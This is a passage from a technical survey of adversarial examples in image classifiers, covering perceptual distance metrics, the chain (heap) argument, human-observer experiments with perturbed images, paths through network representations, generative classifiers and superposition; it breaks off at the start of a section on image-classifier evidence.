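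Attacks aimed only at a classifier can distort the metric too. appliedAI perturbed pictures to fool a VGG network, then added the same perturbations to other pictures, where they seldom changed the label. Although the two sets had similar amounts of noise, LPIPS gave clearly larger distances for the successful attacks when it also used a VGG network. With AlexNet, the gap almost disappeared for PGD but remained for Wasserstein attacks, so using a different network for the metric helps only with some attacks. Sen and colleagues found a similar distortion in distances between final-layer representations. When changes to a picture of a macaw were just visible to people, the median distance was 13.6 along a PGD perturbation and 1.8 for scattered red dots.

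Sen and colleagues also found that SSIM and an earth mover's distance didn't fit their data. They used a one-dimensional earth mover's distance that treats each picture as a histogram, so their result is only weak evidence about the version that moves brightness across a picture. The l3 norm, which attacks rarely use, was the best approximation they tested, but it still left a lot of variation unexplained.

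### The chain argument

Even a perfect record of what people can and can't see would leave a problem. The ancient paradox of the heap starts from the idea that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. The version for pictures has three premises:

1. In a fine enough sequence of pictures, people can't tell neighbours apart.
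2. Two pictures that people can't tell apart deserve the same label.
3. Such a sequence joins a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog.

The first two premises imply that each picture should have the same label as the next. The cat and the dog should therefore have the same label.

The sequence is easy to build with digital pictures. Changing each colour value by one level per step turns the cat picture into the dog picture in at most 255 steps. In Sen's experiment, the median participant did not notice a change to all the values of a panda picture until it reached 9.5 levels, so a one-level step should be well below what most people can see.

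The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. No classifier can satisfy the second premise along the whole sequence. If the labels at the two ends differ, some neighbouring pair must have different labels, because otherwise every input in the sequence would have the same label.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) almost states the second premise when it says that perturbed images that look identical to the original should belong to the same class. Philosophers who think vague words have sharp limits that nobody can discover reject this premise. On their view, one picture in the sequence is the last one that shows a cat, though nobody can tell which.

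In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a dataset for which the second premise is false. Each picture shows a curve, and the label depends on whether the curve crosses itself. An invisibly small change can turn a near miss into a crossing, so they recomputed the true label from the numbers that generate the curve each time they changed those numbers.

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, also reject the second premise near a boundary. Any rule that divides a continuous space of pictures among a fixed list of labels must have points where a tiny change alters the label. (They state this for compact spaces, but the argument needs a connected space, one that doesn't fall into separate pieces.) People have such points too, as with pictures that could show either a dog or a muffin. Turnbull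 and Čevora therefore want a classifier to express well-judged uncertainty near the boundary.

Replacing labels with degrees of confidence weakens the second premise without rejecting it. If pictures that people can't tell apart need only receive similar confidence, confidence in "cat" can fall from 100 per cent to zero over 255 steps, by about 0.4 percentage points per step. The problem returns if something has to act on the answer, because a threshold turns confidence back into a label. Adding an "unsure" label doesn't help, because the sequence then crosses one boundary into "unsure" and another out of it.

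The third premise fails if the classifier only has to handle real photographs. The sequence above passes through double exposures of a cat and a dog, which need no correct label. But computer graphics could turn one animal into the other through a series of plausible creatures, so excluding double exposures may not rule out every such sequence.

Anyone who rejects the first premise needs a stricter idea of telling pictures apart. Suppose a viewer can distinguish the tenth picture from the first, but not the ninth from the first. The viewer then has evidence that the ninth and tenth differ, even if they look the same side by side. If such indirect comparisons count, some neighbours in the sequence can be distinguished.

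The argument shows that some invisible changes must alter the label, but not that typical adversarial examples are unavoidable. A classifier could confine all its changes of label to the doubtful middle of the sequence and keep the labels of clear cats and clear dogs the same. Kindermans and Staats examined whether a network's errors fell near the true boundary by estimating how far each curve was from changing its true label. They trained a network on 66 million pictures and reached 98.75 per cent accuracy. More than half of its ordinary mistakes were very close to the true boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all pictures. Pixel perturbations that were very hard to see lowered accuracy to 12.86 per cent, and the resulting errors were no closer to the true boundary than typical pictures. When the researchers trained the network on noisy pictures, far fewer attacks succeeded, and the remaining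 errors tended to lie near the boundary.

### When a perceptually robust classifier exists

In the 2025 conference paper *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov works out exactly when a classifier can satisfy the second premise for every pair of inputs. He calls two inputs indiscriminable if a person can't tell, at a given time and in a given context, that they are different. Two different inputs that are indiscriminable are doppelgängers. Every input is indiscriminable from itself, and the order of a pair doesn't matter. But the relation need not be transitive: x may be indiscriminable from y, and y from z, while a person can easily tell x from z.

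Weber's law holds that people notice a change in a quantity such as brightness only when it exceeds a fixed proportion of the original value. If the proportion is 10 per cent, people can't tell 100 from 109 or 109 from 118, but they can tell 100 from 118.

The set d(x) contains x and all its doppelgängers. Kamberov uses these sets to define a topology, which determines which sets of inputs are open and which functions are continuous. The open sets are any unions of finite intersections of the sets d(x). A classifier is perceptually regular, or robust, if it never gives two doppelgängers different labels. Each of its classes is then open and has no boundary in this topology, so the labelling is continuous. A change of label that looks abrupt to a person appears as a discontinuity.

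To test whether a robust classifier exists, Kamberov groups together all inputs connected by a finite chain of doppelgängers. A robust classifier must give every input in a group the same label, because the label can't change between doppelgängers, so it can't use more labels than there are groups. Conversely, if there are at least as many groups as labels, assigning whole groups to labels produces a robust classifier. For example, three groups can be divided between two labels in three ways, ignoring which label is which.

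Under Weber's law, every range of positive values, such as 100 to 1,000, forms a single group, so any classifier with two labels must give different labels to some doppelgängers. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* contrasts this with a range in which people can always tell values below a certain point from values above it. That range forms two groups, and there is exactly one robust way to divide it into two classes.

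A classifier can meet this condition for robustness and still label whole groups wrongly. If steps of one grey level are always invisible, all digital pictures of a given size belong to one group, so no classifier that covers them all and uses two labels can be robust. Real photographs alone might form several groups, but nobody has shown whether they do.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that, for certain classes of problem, no classifier can avoid small-norm adversarial changes. Kamberov's positive result doesn't contradict this, because he requires the changed picture to be indiscriminable from the original, and two pictures can be close in a norm and still look different.

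He also shows that, when a robust and correct classifier exists, every mistake of a sufficiently accurate classifier has a doppelgänger with a different label. Improving accuracy and improving robustness are then the same task. But if an input's doppelgängers make up only a millionth of its class, the result applies only if the classifier recognises more than 99.9999 per cent of each class.

### Limits on each step and on the total

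The chain argument limits only the difference between neighbours, while the definition of an adversarial path limits the total change. In the Weber example, the sequence 100, 109, 118 stays within the limit on neighbours but exceeds the limit on total change, because people can tell 118 from 100.

A limit on the total change from the original picture prevents an adversarial path from going all the way from a clear cat to a clear dog. A classifier can then be robust at both of those pictures, even though it can't be robust at every picture in between. The perceptual version of PGD limits each step to a small LPIPS distance, which keeps the linear approximation reasonable, and sets a larger limit on the total distance from the original picture.

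Perceptual limits, like limits on rotation, can rule out the straight path to a permitted picture. Suppose one picture has black and white stripes four pixels wide, and a second has the same pattern moved sideways by four pixels. The two look almost identical, but every black pixel in one is white in the other, so the picture halfway along the straight path is uniform grey.

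## What human observers see

Most researchers assume that people will still give a picture its original label if the perturbation is small in some norm. Several groups have tested this assumption on human viewers, and the results depend heavily on which model produced the perturbation.

### Perturbations from standard and adversarially trained models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report the largest effects on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. "ANN" means artificial neural network, and "robustified" means adversarially trained. They used photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They generated the perturbations using four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they used projected gradient descent to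 make both untargeted and targeted perturbations.

In the experiment, 119 people recruited online viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each, then chose one of nine labelled buttons with no time limit. Perturbations from the standard model hardly affected their answers, even at an l2 budget of 30. At that same budget, untargeted perturbations from the model trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90 per cent of answers off the original category. Perturbations from the models trained with budgets of 1 and 10 had less effect. The effect was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

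The 90 per cent figure doesn't show that people saw a different animal. The viewers had no "none of these" button, and someone guessing at random among nine categories would be wrong 89 per cent of the time. A perturbation that made every animal unrecognisable would therefore produce almost the same figure.

The targeted perturbations are better evidence. At a budget of 30, people chose the intended category about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended photographs with pictures from the target category and scaled the change down to the same budget. These blends did not make people choose the target more often. The targeted perturbations also worked on other starting pictures:

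| Starting picture | Answers matching the target |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original dataset | 60% |
| The same nine categories from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The high figure for noise may be partly due to the forced choice. Noise contains no other animal, so even a faint hint of a bird makes "bird" the best of the nine answers. For some categories, the perturbed noise often looked unconvincing.

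Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second ResNet-50 that had the same adversarial training but different random starting weights. They used a second model because nobody can compute gradients for a human viewer. It took about twice the perturbation to change people's answers as often as this model's. People might be more sensitive to perturbations designed for human vision, so Gaziv and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on human sensitivity.

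*L-WISE* (2024) describes the reverse, using an adversarially trained model to perturb pictures so that the score of the correct category rises. People's accuracy rose as the l2 budget grew. Perturbations from such models can therefore add information that people use, as well as remove it.

### What "wormholes" means

Gaziv and colleagues borrow the word "wormhole" from physics for a small change in pixel space that takes a viewer from one category to a very different one. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in the l2 norm, but a change of 30 was often enough to make people report a different animal. They suggest that wormholes exist near arbitrary pictures, but they don't claim that every picture has one to every category or that their models find them all.

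Viewers reported only what animal they saw. They did not compare the picture with the original or say whether it looked altered, so the experiment doesn't show that people's perception jumps while the picture hardly seems to change, as the term could suggest. The budget of 30 doesn't establish that the changes are hard to see either, because it came from a separate estimate of how much random noise people can tolerate and still recognise objects, and people can recognise a dog through noise they plainly see.

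Other measurements suggest that most changes of this size are visible. On a 224 by 224 picture, an l2 size of 30 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 grey levels. Sen and colleagues found a median threshold of 9.5 levels for a panda picture, which is an l2 size of about 14. In pilot tests by McNeal and Ratan Murty, an l2 size of 5 was below the threshold for detecting noise. A size of 30 is about twice the first figure and six times the second, though neither applies exactly to Gaziv's pictures because visibility also depends on the pattern.

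The budget is also large enough to change what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of only 19. Much of the distance between two photographs comes from differences in background, lighting and position, which don't matter for naming the animal. An adversarially trained model can use its whole budget on the features that do matter. The "wormholes" are therefore more likely to redraw the animal efficiently than to alter what people see through invisible changes.

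### Brief glimpses

An earlier experiment, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used perturbations from ten networks without adversarial training. Elsayed and colleagues gave some of the networks an extra layer that blurred the edges of the picture, as human vision does, so that the attack would not rely on detail people can't see. They let each colour value change by up to 32 grey levels, which they intended to be noticeable.

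The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and general appearance but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of labels, while the upright versions succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

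People also made more mistakes with the upright versions, but the difference was much smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse on upright than on flipped perturbations, and for spiders and snakes, 16 of 24 did.

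In a further test, neither of the available answers was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations did more than damage the image.

With unlimited time, people generally gave the original label. In a later check using pictures of cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people still made errors on 13.5 per cent of adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of controls. They suggest that large perturbations may hide details that distinguish the two animals.

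Elsayed's perturbations could change each value by up to 32 levels, compared with the equivalent of 20 in Gaziv's experiment, but they affected people far less. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but Gaziv's comparison of models at equal budgets also suggests that a perturbation's effect on people doesn't depend only on its size.

### Small biases with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 grey levels, with no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Since both versions came from the same photograph, participants could not base their choice on what it actually showed.

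They ran three versions of the experiment, each with nearly 400 people:

| Pair of perturbations | Choices above 50%, in percentage points | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Towards and away from the correct class | 3 to 5 | One may simply look sharper |
| Towards a wrong class, and its mirror image | 5 to 7 | One may look more distorted |
| Towards two different wrong classes | 5 to 7 | The question may seem nonsensical |

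The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, averaged over all four perturbation sizes. The third version gives the strongest evidence that people responded to the class itself, because their choices between the same two pictures depended on which class the question named. In a separate control for the second version, the adversarial picture did look more distorted, but this did not seem to explain people's choices.

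Perturbations of 2 grey levels, the smallest size, had a real but tiny effect on people. In the third version, people chose the predicted picture 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If viewers guess whenever they don't follow the perturbation, people followed it in only 4 per cent of trials and the network in about 71 per cent.

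A bias in a forced choice also does not mean that people would label the picture differently. Someone can say that one omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another and still call both omelettes. When people labelled single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

The list of permitted answers can also affect the result. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that participants had few answers to choose from and were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When these researchers controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement between people and machines fell to near chance. This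 criticism applies less to Veerabadran's matched pairs, but it is a reason not to treat every forced choice as a report of what someone sees.

### Perturbations aimed at the visual system

McNeal and Ratan Murty's perturbations target predicted brain responses instead of class labels. In one analysis, they fixed how much the predicted response had to change and increased the perturbation until it produced that change. Adversarially trained networks needed larger perturbations, which changed the pictures in recognisable ways. Targeting a brain area that responds to faces made pictures more or less face-like, and targeting one that responds to scenes turned people in the pictures into parts of the background. Standard networks needed much smaller perturbations, which had no recognisable meaning. This difference matches Gaziv's behavioural results, but McNeal and Ratan Murty have not yet tested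 their predictions on viewers or brains.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on the brains of three macaques. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. On the first day, they measured responses to ordinary photographs and fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to them. Overnight, they computed image perturbations meant to raise activity at chosen recording sites without changing it at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed images.

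At one site, ordinary pictures had produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes per second, and the perturbed versions produced 514 on average. The researchers could still barely see the perturbations, though they did not test what people or monkeys perceived. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this brain area may correspond to a similar perception. If so, even a large change in neural activity doesn't prove that the viewer labels the picture differently.

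### Do robust models share people's boundaries?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained models divide pictures into categories the way people do, as Gaziv's results might suggest. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the classifiers would confidently give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between those two labels.

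The classifiers agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed to target them. The average had to be 50 per cent, because a person who agrees with one classifier in a pair disagrees with the other, so the important result is that no classifier did much better than its rivals. One that matched human judgement could have scored more than 85 per cent, which is how often the majority answer of other participants predicted each person's choices.

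Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of typical agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these models, higher robust accuracy did not predict better agreement with people.

Reznik's results are consistent with Gaziv's. A perturbation can affect both a model and a person if they use some of the same features to recognize a dog, even if their boundaries lie in different places. The generated pictures did not have to stay close to any photograph, and adversarial training directly constrains a model only near its training images. But Reznik's results mean that a robust model's label can't replace a human check.

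### When a person's label changes along the path

For standard image classifiers, it is usually safe to assume that people's labels stay fixed. The shortest adversarial paths are very short, and people mostly kept the original label even when Gaziv and colleagues used much larger perturbations generated using a standard model.

The assumption is less safe for adversarially trained models, because an attack on them has to make larger changes, which often alter features that people use too, as in the morphs by Tsipras and colleagues. Such a path may start as an adversarial path and end as an ordinary morph. Gaziv's factor of two suggests that the model's label would usually change first, so that along part of the path only the model has switched. However, the researchers ran a separate search for each budget, so their pictures don't form a single path. Locating that part would require showing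 people successive pictures from the same path.

Different people may see the label change at different points along a path. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated nearly 20,000 images of digits that were near networks' decision boundaries or that two networks labelled differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, whose answers clearly varied for more than half of the images. One network's uncertainty about an image was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about it (rank correlation 0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. Training on one person's answers further improved predictions for that person, so some of the differences between people were consistent.

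The human label at each point on a path is better described by the share of viewers who give each answer than by a single answer. Whether viewers notice a change has to be tested separately, because a viewer can see that a picture of a dog has changed and still call it a dog.

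## Paths through a model's internal representations

An adversarial path that a viewer barely notices still has to move the network's activations from a region where one class scores highest to a region where another does. This raises the question of how far the activations move, and whether a short path through the pixels becomes a long path through a hidden layer.

### How a layer stretches distances

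Let φ(x) be one layer's representation of the picture x. A path of inputs g(t) then produces the path of activations φ(g(t)). A small step δ from x changes the representation by roughly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of φ at x, a matrix in which each row is the gradient of one activation with respect to the input values.

Suppose a picture has two values, the layer has two activations, and the rows of J are (6, 8) and (0.4, −0.3). Input steps of the same length then have very different effects:

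| Input step | Length | Change in activations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.04) | 0.6 |
| (0.08, −0.06) | 0.1 | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 |

J multiplies the length of a step by at most 10, for steps along (0.6, 0.8), and by at least 0.5, for steps along (0.8, −0.6). These two factors are the singular values of J, and the two input directions are its right singular vectors. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions like these.

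McNeal and Ratan Murty use the directions with the largest singular values to find the pixel changes that most alter the predicted response of a whole brain region. An attack on a single output instead follows that output's gradient, which can point in a very different direction. If the margin in the example depends only on the second activation, a step along (0.6, 0.8) moves the representation by 1 but leaves the margin unchanged. A step along (0.8, −0.6) moves the representation by only 0.05, but no other step of that length changes the margin more. So a large movement in a hidden layer doesn't mean the label is close to changing.

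### Distance measured through the network

The pullback metric measures an input step by the change it causes in the activations:

length of δ = ‖Jδ‖ = √(δᵀJᵀJδ)

The length of a whole path is the integral of ‖J(g(t)) g′(t)‖ from t = 0 to t = 1, where J(g(t)) is the Jacobian at the point g(t). This is the ordinary length of the path the activations trace. LPIPS is similar, but it compares only the activations at the two endpoints.

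Some input steps have zero length under this metric. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) describes these as the directions that the network collapses to zero. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 picture to 2,048 before it computes the class scores, so at least 148,480 independent input directions have zero length at that layer. Entire curves can also have zero length, as *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) points out. Every activation in the layer stays constant along such a curve, whereas level-set traversal keeps one confidence value nearly constant.

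A network that separates two classes has to stretch the space between them somewhere. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) illustrates this with a network of three neurons that classifies points on a circle. The network's pullback metric was stretched around the class boundaries, so a step there moved the activations further than a step of the same size elsewhere.

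The Jacobian describes only very small steps. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, tested how far its predictions hold by perturbing images in random directions at 17 step sizes. They divided the average squared movement of the representation by the Jacobian's prediction. In trained networks, this ratio stayed near 1 for small steps, rose above 1 at intermediate sizes, where the representation moved further than predicted, and eventually fell. Untrained networks showed no such peak, and neither did a network trained on random labels, although it had memorised 89.5 per cent of them.

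Adversarial training reduced the predicted squared movement about 2,000-fold, or roughly 45-fold in distance. It also moved the peak to steps 10 to 30 times larger. These are averages over random directions, so they give little information about the few directions that attacks use. If a Jacobian had one singular value of 10 and the other 150,527 were zero, a random step of length 1 would typically move the representation by 0.026, while the worst step of that length would move it by 10.

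### Three searches that use representations

Researchers use representations to look for adversarial examples in several ways, and the results don't all correspond to pictures.

| Search | Objective | Constraint | Does a real input attain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Minimise the distance to another picture's representation | The pixels stay within a budget | Yes, because the search changes the picture itself |
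| Direct activation change | Minimise the change to the activations | The label changes | Not necessarily |
| Latent-space search | Maximise the classifier's loss | The code given to an image generator stays within a budget | Yes, although the generated picture may look unnatural |

### Matching another picture's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with a source picture and a guide picture from another class. They looked for a picture x that minimises

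‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖²

while no colour value differs from the source by more than 10 grey levels. The class labels play no part in this objective. Even so, in 95 of 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's label, and it never kept the source's label.

Sabour and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. Ten levels is slightly above the median threshold that Sen and colleagues found for one picture, so some viewers might notice the changes. But Sabour and colleagues saw no trace of the guide in any of the altered pictures.

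The search worked much better in late layers than in early ones. In the last hidden layer, a budget of 5 levels reduced the distance between the altered picture's representation and the guide's to 32 per cent of its original value, and a budget of 10 reduced it to 12 per cent. In the second convolutional layer, a budget of 10 reduced it only to 66 per cent. One would expect this if each layer adds to the stretching.

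The altered pictures' representations also looked ordinary. In 71 per cent of cases, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the representations of other pictures. Sabour and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the representations around each guide and found that the altered pictures fitted it well, whereas pictures from an ordinary label-changing attack did not fit the corresponding model around their nearest neighbour. A detector for unusual activations could therefore miss a feature-matching attack.

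To test whether near-linearity explains these results, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source, φ(source) + J(x − source), and repeated the search. The resulting pictures all remained at least 80 per cent of the original distance from the guide. The Jacobian at the source can give an initial direction, but in this experiment it was not enough to find the whole path.

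Training doesn't seem to be necessary either. With a budget of 10 levels, the distance in the last hidden layer also fell to 12 per cent of its original value when CaffeNet had random orthogonal weights, and to 26 per cent when it had ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture is partly responsible. Their method was less reliable on low-resolution pictures and handwritten characters, where they sometimes had to raise the budget until the guide became visible.

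*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) also reports that it is easy to make pairs of pictures that look completely different but have similar representations. It concludes that the distance between two pictures' representations in a standard network doesn't match how different the pictures look to people.

### Changing the activations directly

A researcher can also leave the picture unchanged and alter the network's internal representation of it, φ(x), by finding the smallest η such that the remaining layers give φ(x) + η a different label. In most classifiers, only a linear classifier follows the last hidden layer, so at that layer the distance formula for linear classifiers gives the exact size of the smallest η.

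Changing a model's activations directly may produce a vector that matches no image. ReLU activations are never negative, for example, so no input can produce a vector with a negative entry. If a layer has more activations than there are input values, the vectors that inputs can produce form a lower-dimensional surface within the representation space, and almost any direct change moves off that surface.

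Even when a picture can produce the required change in activations, the size of that change indicates little about how much the picture itself must change. In the two-value example, suppose the layer is exactly linear and the label changes when one activation rises by 1.

| Activation that decides the label | Distance in the layer | Shortest distance in the input |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 |
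| Second | 1 | 2 |

Distances in a layer can still give a lower bound on distances in the input. Any adversarial picture must move the representation at least as far as the smallest label-changing η. If the layers that produce the representation can't stretch a distance by more than a factor of L, the picture must differ from the original by at least ‖η‖/L. In the example L is 10, so the bound is 0.1 in both rows. It is exact when the first activation decides the label and 20 times too small when the second does. The bound holds even if no picture produces φ(x) + η.

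In a student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu ran GoogLeNet on an adversarial picture but replaced one filter's output with its output for the original picture. They then measured how much of the original gap between the scores of the correct and wrong classes this restored. The best single filter restored about 20 percentage points more than the average filter. For 254 of the 256 pictures, the best filter was in layer 32 or later.

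Across the 256 pictures, 184 different filters were the best for at least one picture, so Rathi and Yu found no general "adversarial" component. Their significance test compares the largest effect among thousands of filters with zero, which is too easy to pass because the largest of many random effects would also be above zero. The concentration in late layers is more informative, and it fits Sabour's finding that small pixel changes affect late representations more than early ones. Since the patched network combines activations from two pictures, its internal state may be one that no single picture would produce.

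### Natural-looking paths through a latent space

An image generator can keep every picture on a path looking natural. A decoder turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and an encoder finds a code for a given picture. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) encode a picture as z and look for a change ζ that maximises the classifier's loss on the decoded picture dec(z + ζ), keeping every entry of ζ between −0.3 and 0.3. The pictures dec(z + tζ), for t from 0 to 1, form a path that is straight in latent space but usually curved in pixel space.

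They trained a separate generator for each class, so that a generator for the digit 5 would produce only 5s. The resulting errors involved recognisable changes, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The search keeps the picture's true class the same but doesn't require the change to be hard to see. Its paths therefore count as adversarial paths only if they also stay within a limit on visible change.

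Stutz and colleagues also used generators to test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They built a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly. For each ordinary adversarial example, they searched for the nearest picture on the manifold. It was almost always the original picture, so the perturbations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

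The researchers trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 pictures and tested both kinds of attack on them. As test accuracy improved, latent-space attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary test errors found by a search. This is convincing for the letters. For photographs of faces, the generators were too poor for most of the altered pictures to look realistic, so the search did not stay on the true manifold.

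Staying on the manifold doesn't guarantee that a path changes anything meaningful. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) seek a series of pictures that, unlike an adversarial path, shows a person what would have to change for the label to change. They argue that earlier searches often ended at adversarial examples on the manifold because those searches measured distance using pixels or a standard classifier's activations, both of which an attack can exploit.

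Their method measures distance with the activations of adversarially trained networks, and optimises a whole sequence of latent codes instead of moving one code at a time:

1. It joins the original picture's code to the code of a real picture from the target class.
2. It holds both ends fixed and moves the codes in between to minimise the sum of squared activation changes between neighbouring pictures.
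3. It frees the far end and adds a classification loss, whose weight grows during the search.
4. At intervals, it looks along the path for the closest picture that already has the target label, and makes that picture the new end.

Squaring the changes favors equal steps as well as a short path. Two steps of length 2 have squares that sum to 8, while steps of 1 and 3 cover the same distance but have squares that sum to 10. Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three image datasets.

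### Attack trajectories in a generative classifier

In most networks, many pictures share a representation, and some activation vectors correspond to no picture. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) uses an invertible network, which turns a 224 by 224 picture into 150,528 latent values and can turn them back. Every latent vector therefore corresponds to exactly one list of colour values, though some of those values may fall outside the valid range. Each class has a centre in the latent space, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre.

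This lets researchers follow an attack through the latent space. Mackowiak and colleagues made a version with ten classes whose centres lie in one plane, and plotted four Carlini–Wagner attacks aimed at the class "harvestman", a relative of spiders. Each attack first crossed into the target's region and continued until it had the required margin, then moved around inside the region to make the perturbation smaller. Attacks on the full model with 1,000 classes did the same, although a flat plot can't show that model's boundaries.

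Confidence depends on the difference between the squared distances to the class centres, so the attacks could succeed without approaching the target's centre. If two classes have centres at 0 and 4 on a line, the log odds in favour of the second class are 4z − 8 at position z. They are 8 at the second class's centre and 32 at z = 10, far from both classes. An attack that maximises confidence therefore ends up far from any normal picture, where Mackowiak and colleagues could detect it almost perfectly for most versions of the model.

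The paper concludes that generative classifiers need perturbations about twice as large as a ResNet-50 does, but this holds only for versions trained mainly to model the pictures. When the attack needed hardly any margin, the average perturbation was 0.016 for the most generative classifier, 0.007 to 0.009 for versions trained mainly to classify, and 0.008 for ResNet-50. The most generative classifier was also less accurate than ResNet-50, at 67.3 per cent compared with 77.4.

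### Superposition

Two papers from 2025 suggest that networks are vulnerable because of how they pack information into a layer. In this account, a feature is a property of the input, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 500 activations has only 500 perpendicular directions, but it can store more than 500 features if some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Since most features are absent from any one picture, the overlaps usually do little harm.

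If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, reading feature j from the activations h gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. The sum is interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.1. An attack that raises each of them by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for fur, without adding any fur. This is the same kind of accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels, but with features in place of pixel values.

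Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. Their network passes the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. When they gave that layer as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When they kept the layer size fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell.

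The account may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles, the same perturbation exploits the same overlaps in both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were in separately trained networks by changing how strongly the inputs were correlated. Attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time with uncorrelated inputs, 33 per cent when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and 98 per cent when correlations linked all the classes.

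Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the ones their theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The network is linear, and the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so PGD should follow it whether or not the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer in the training data, the network stored more of them and attacks caused larger reconstruction errors. The network was less vulnerable when it stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

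The evidence from image classifiers is less direct:

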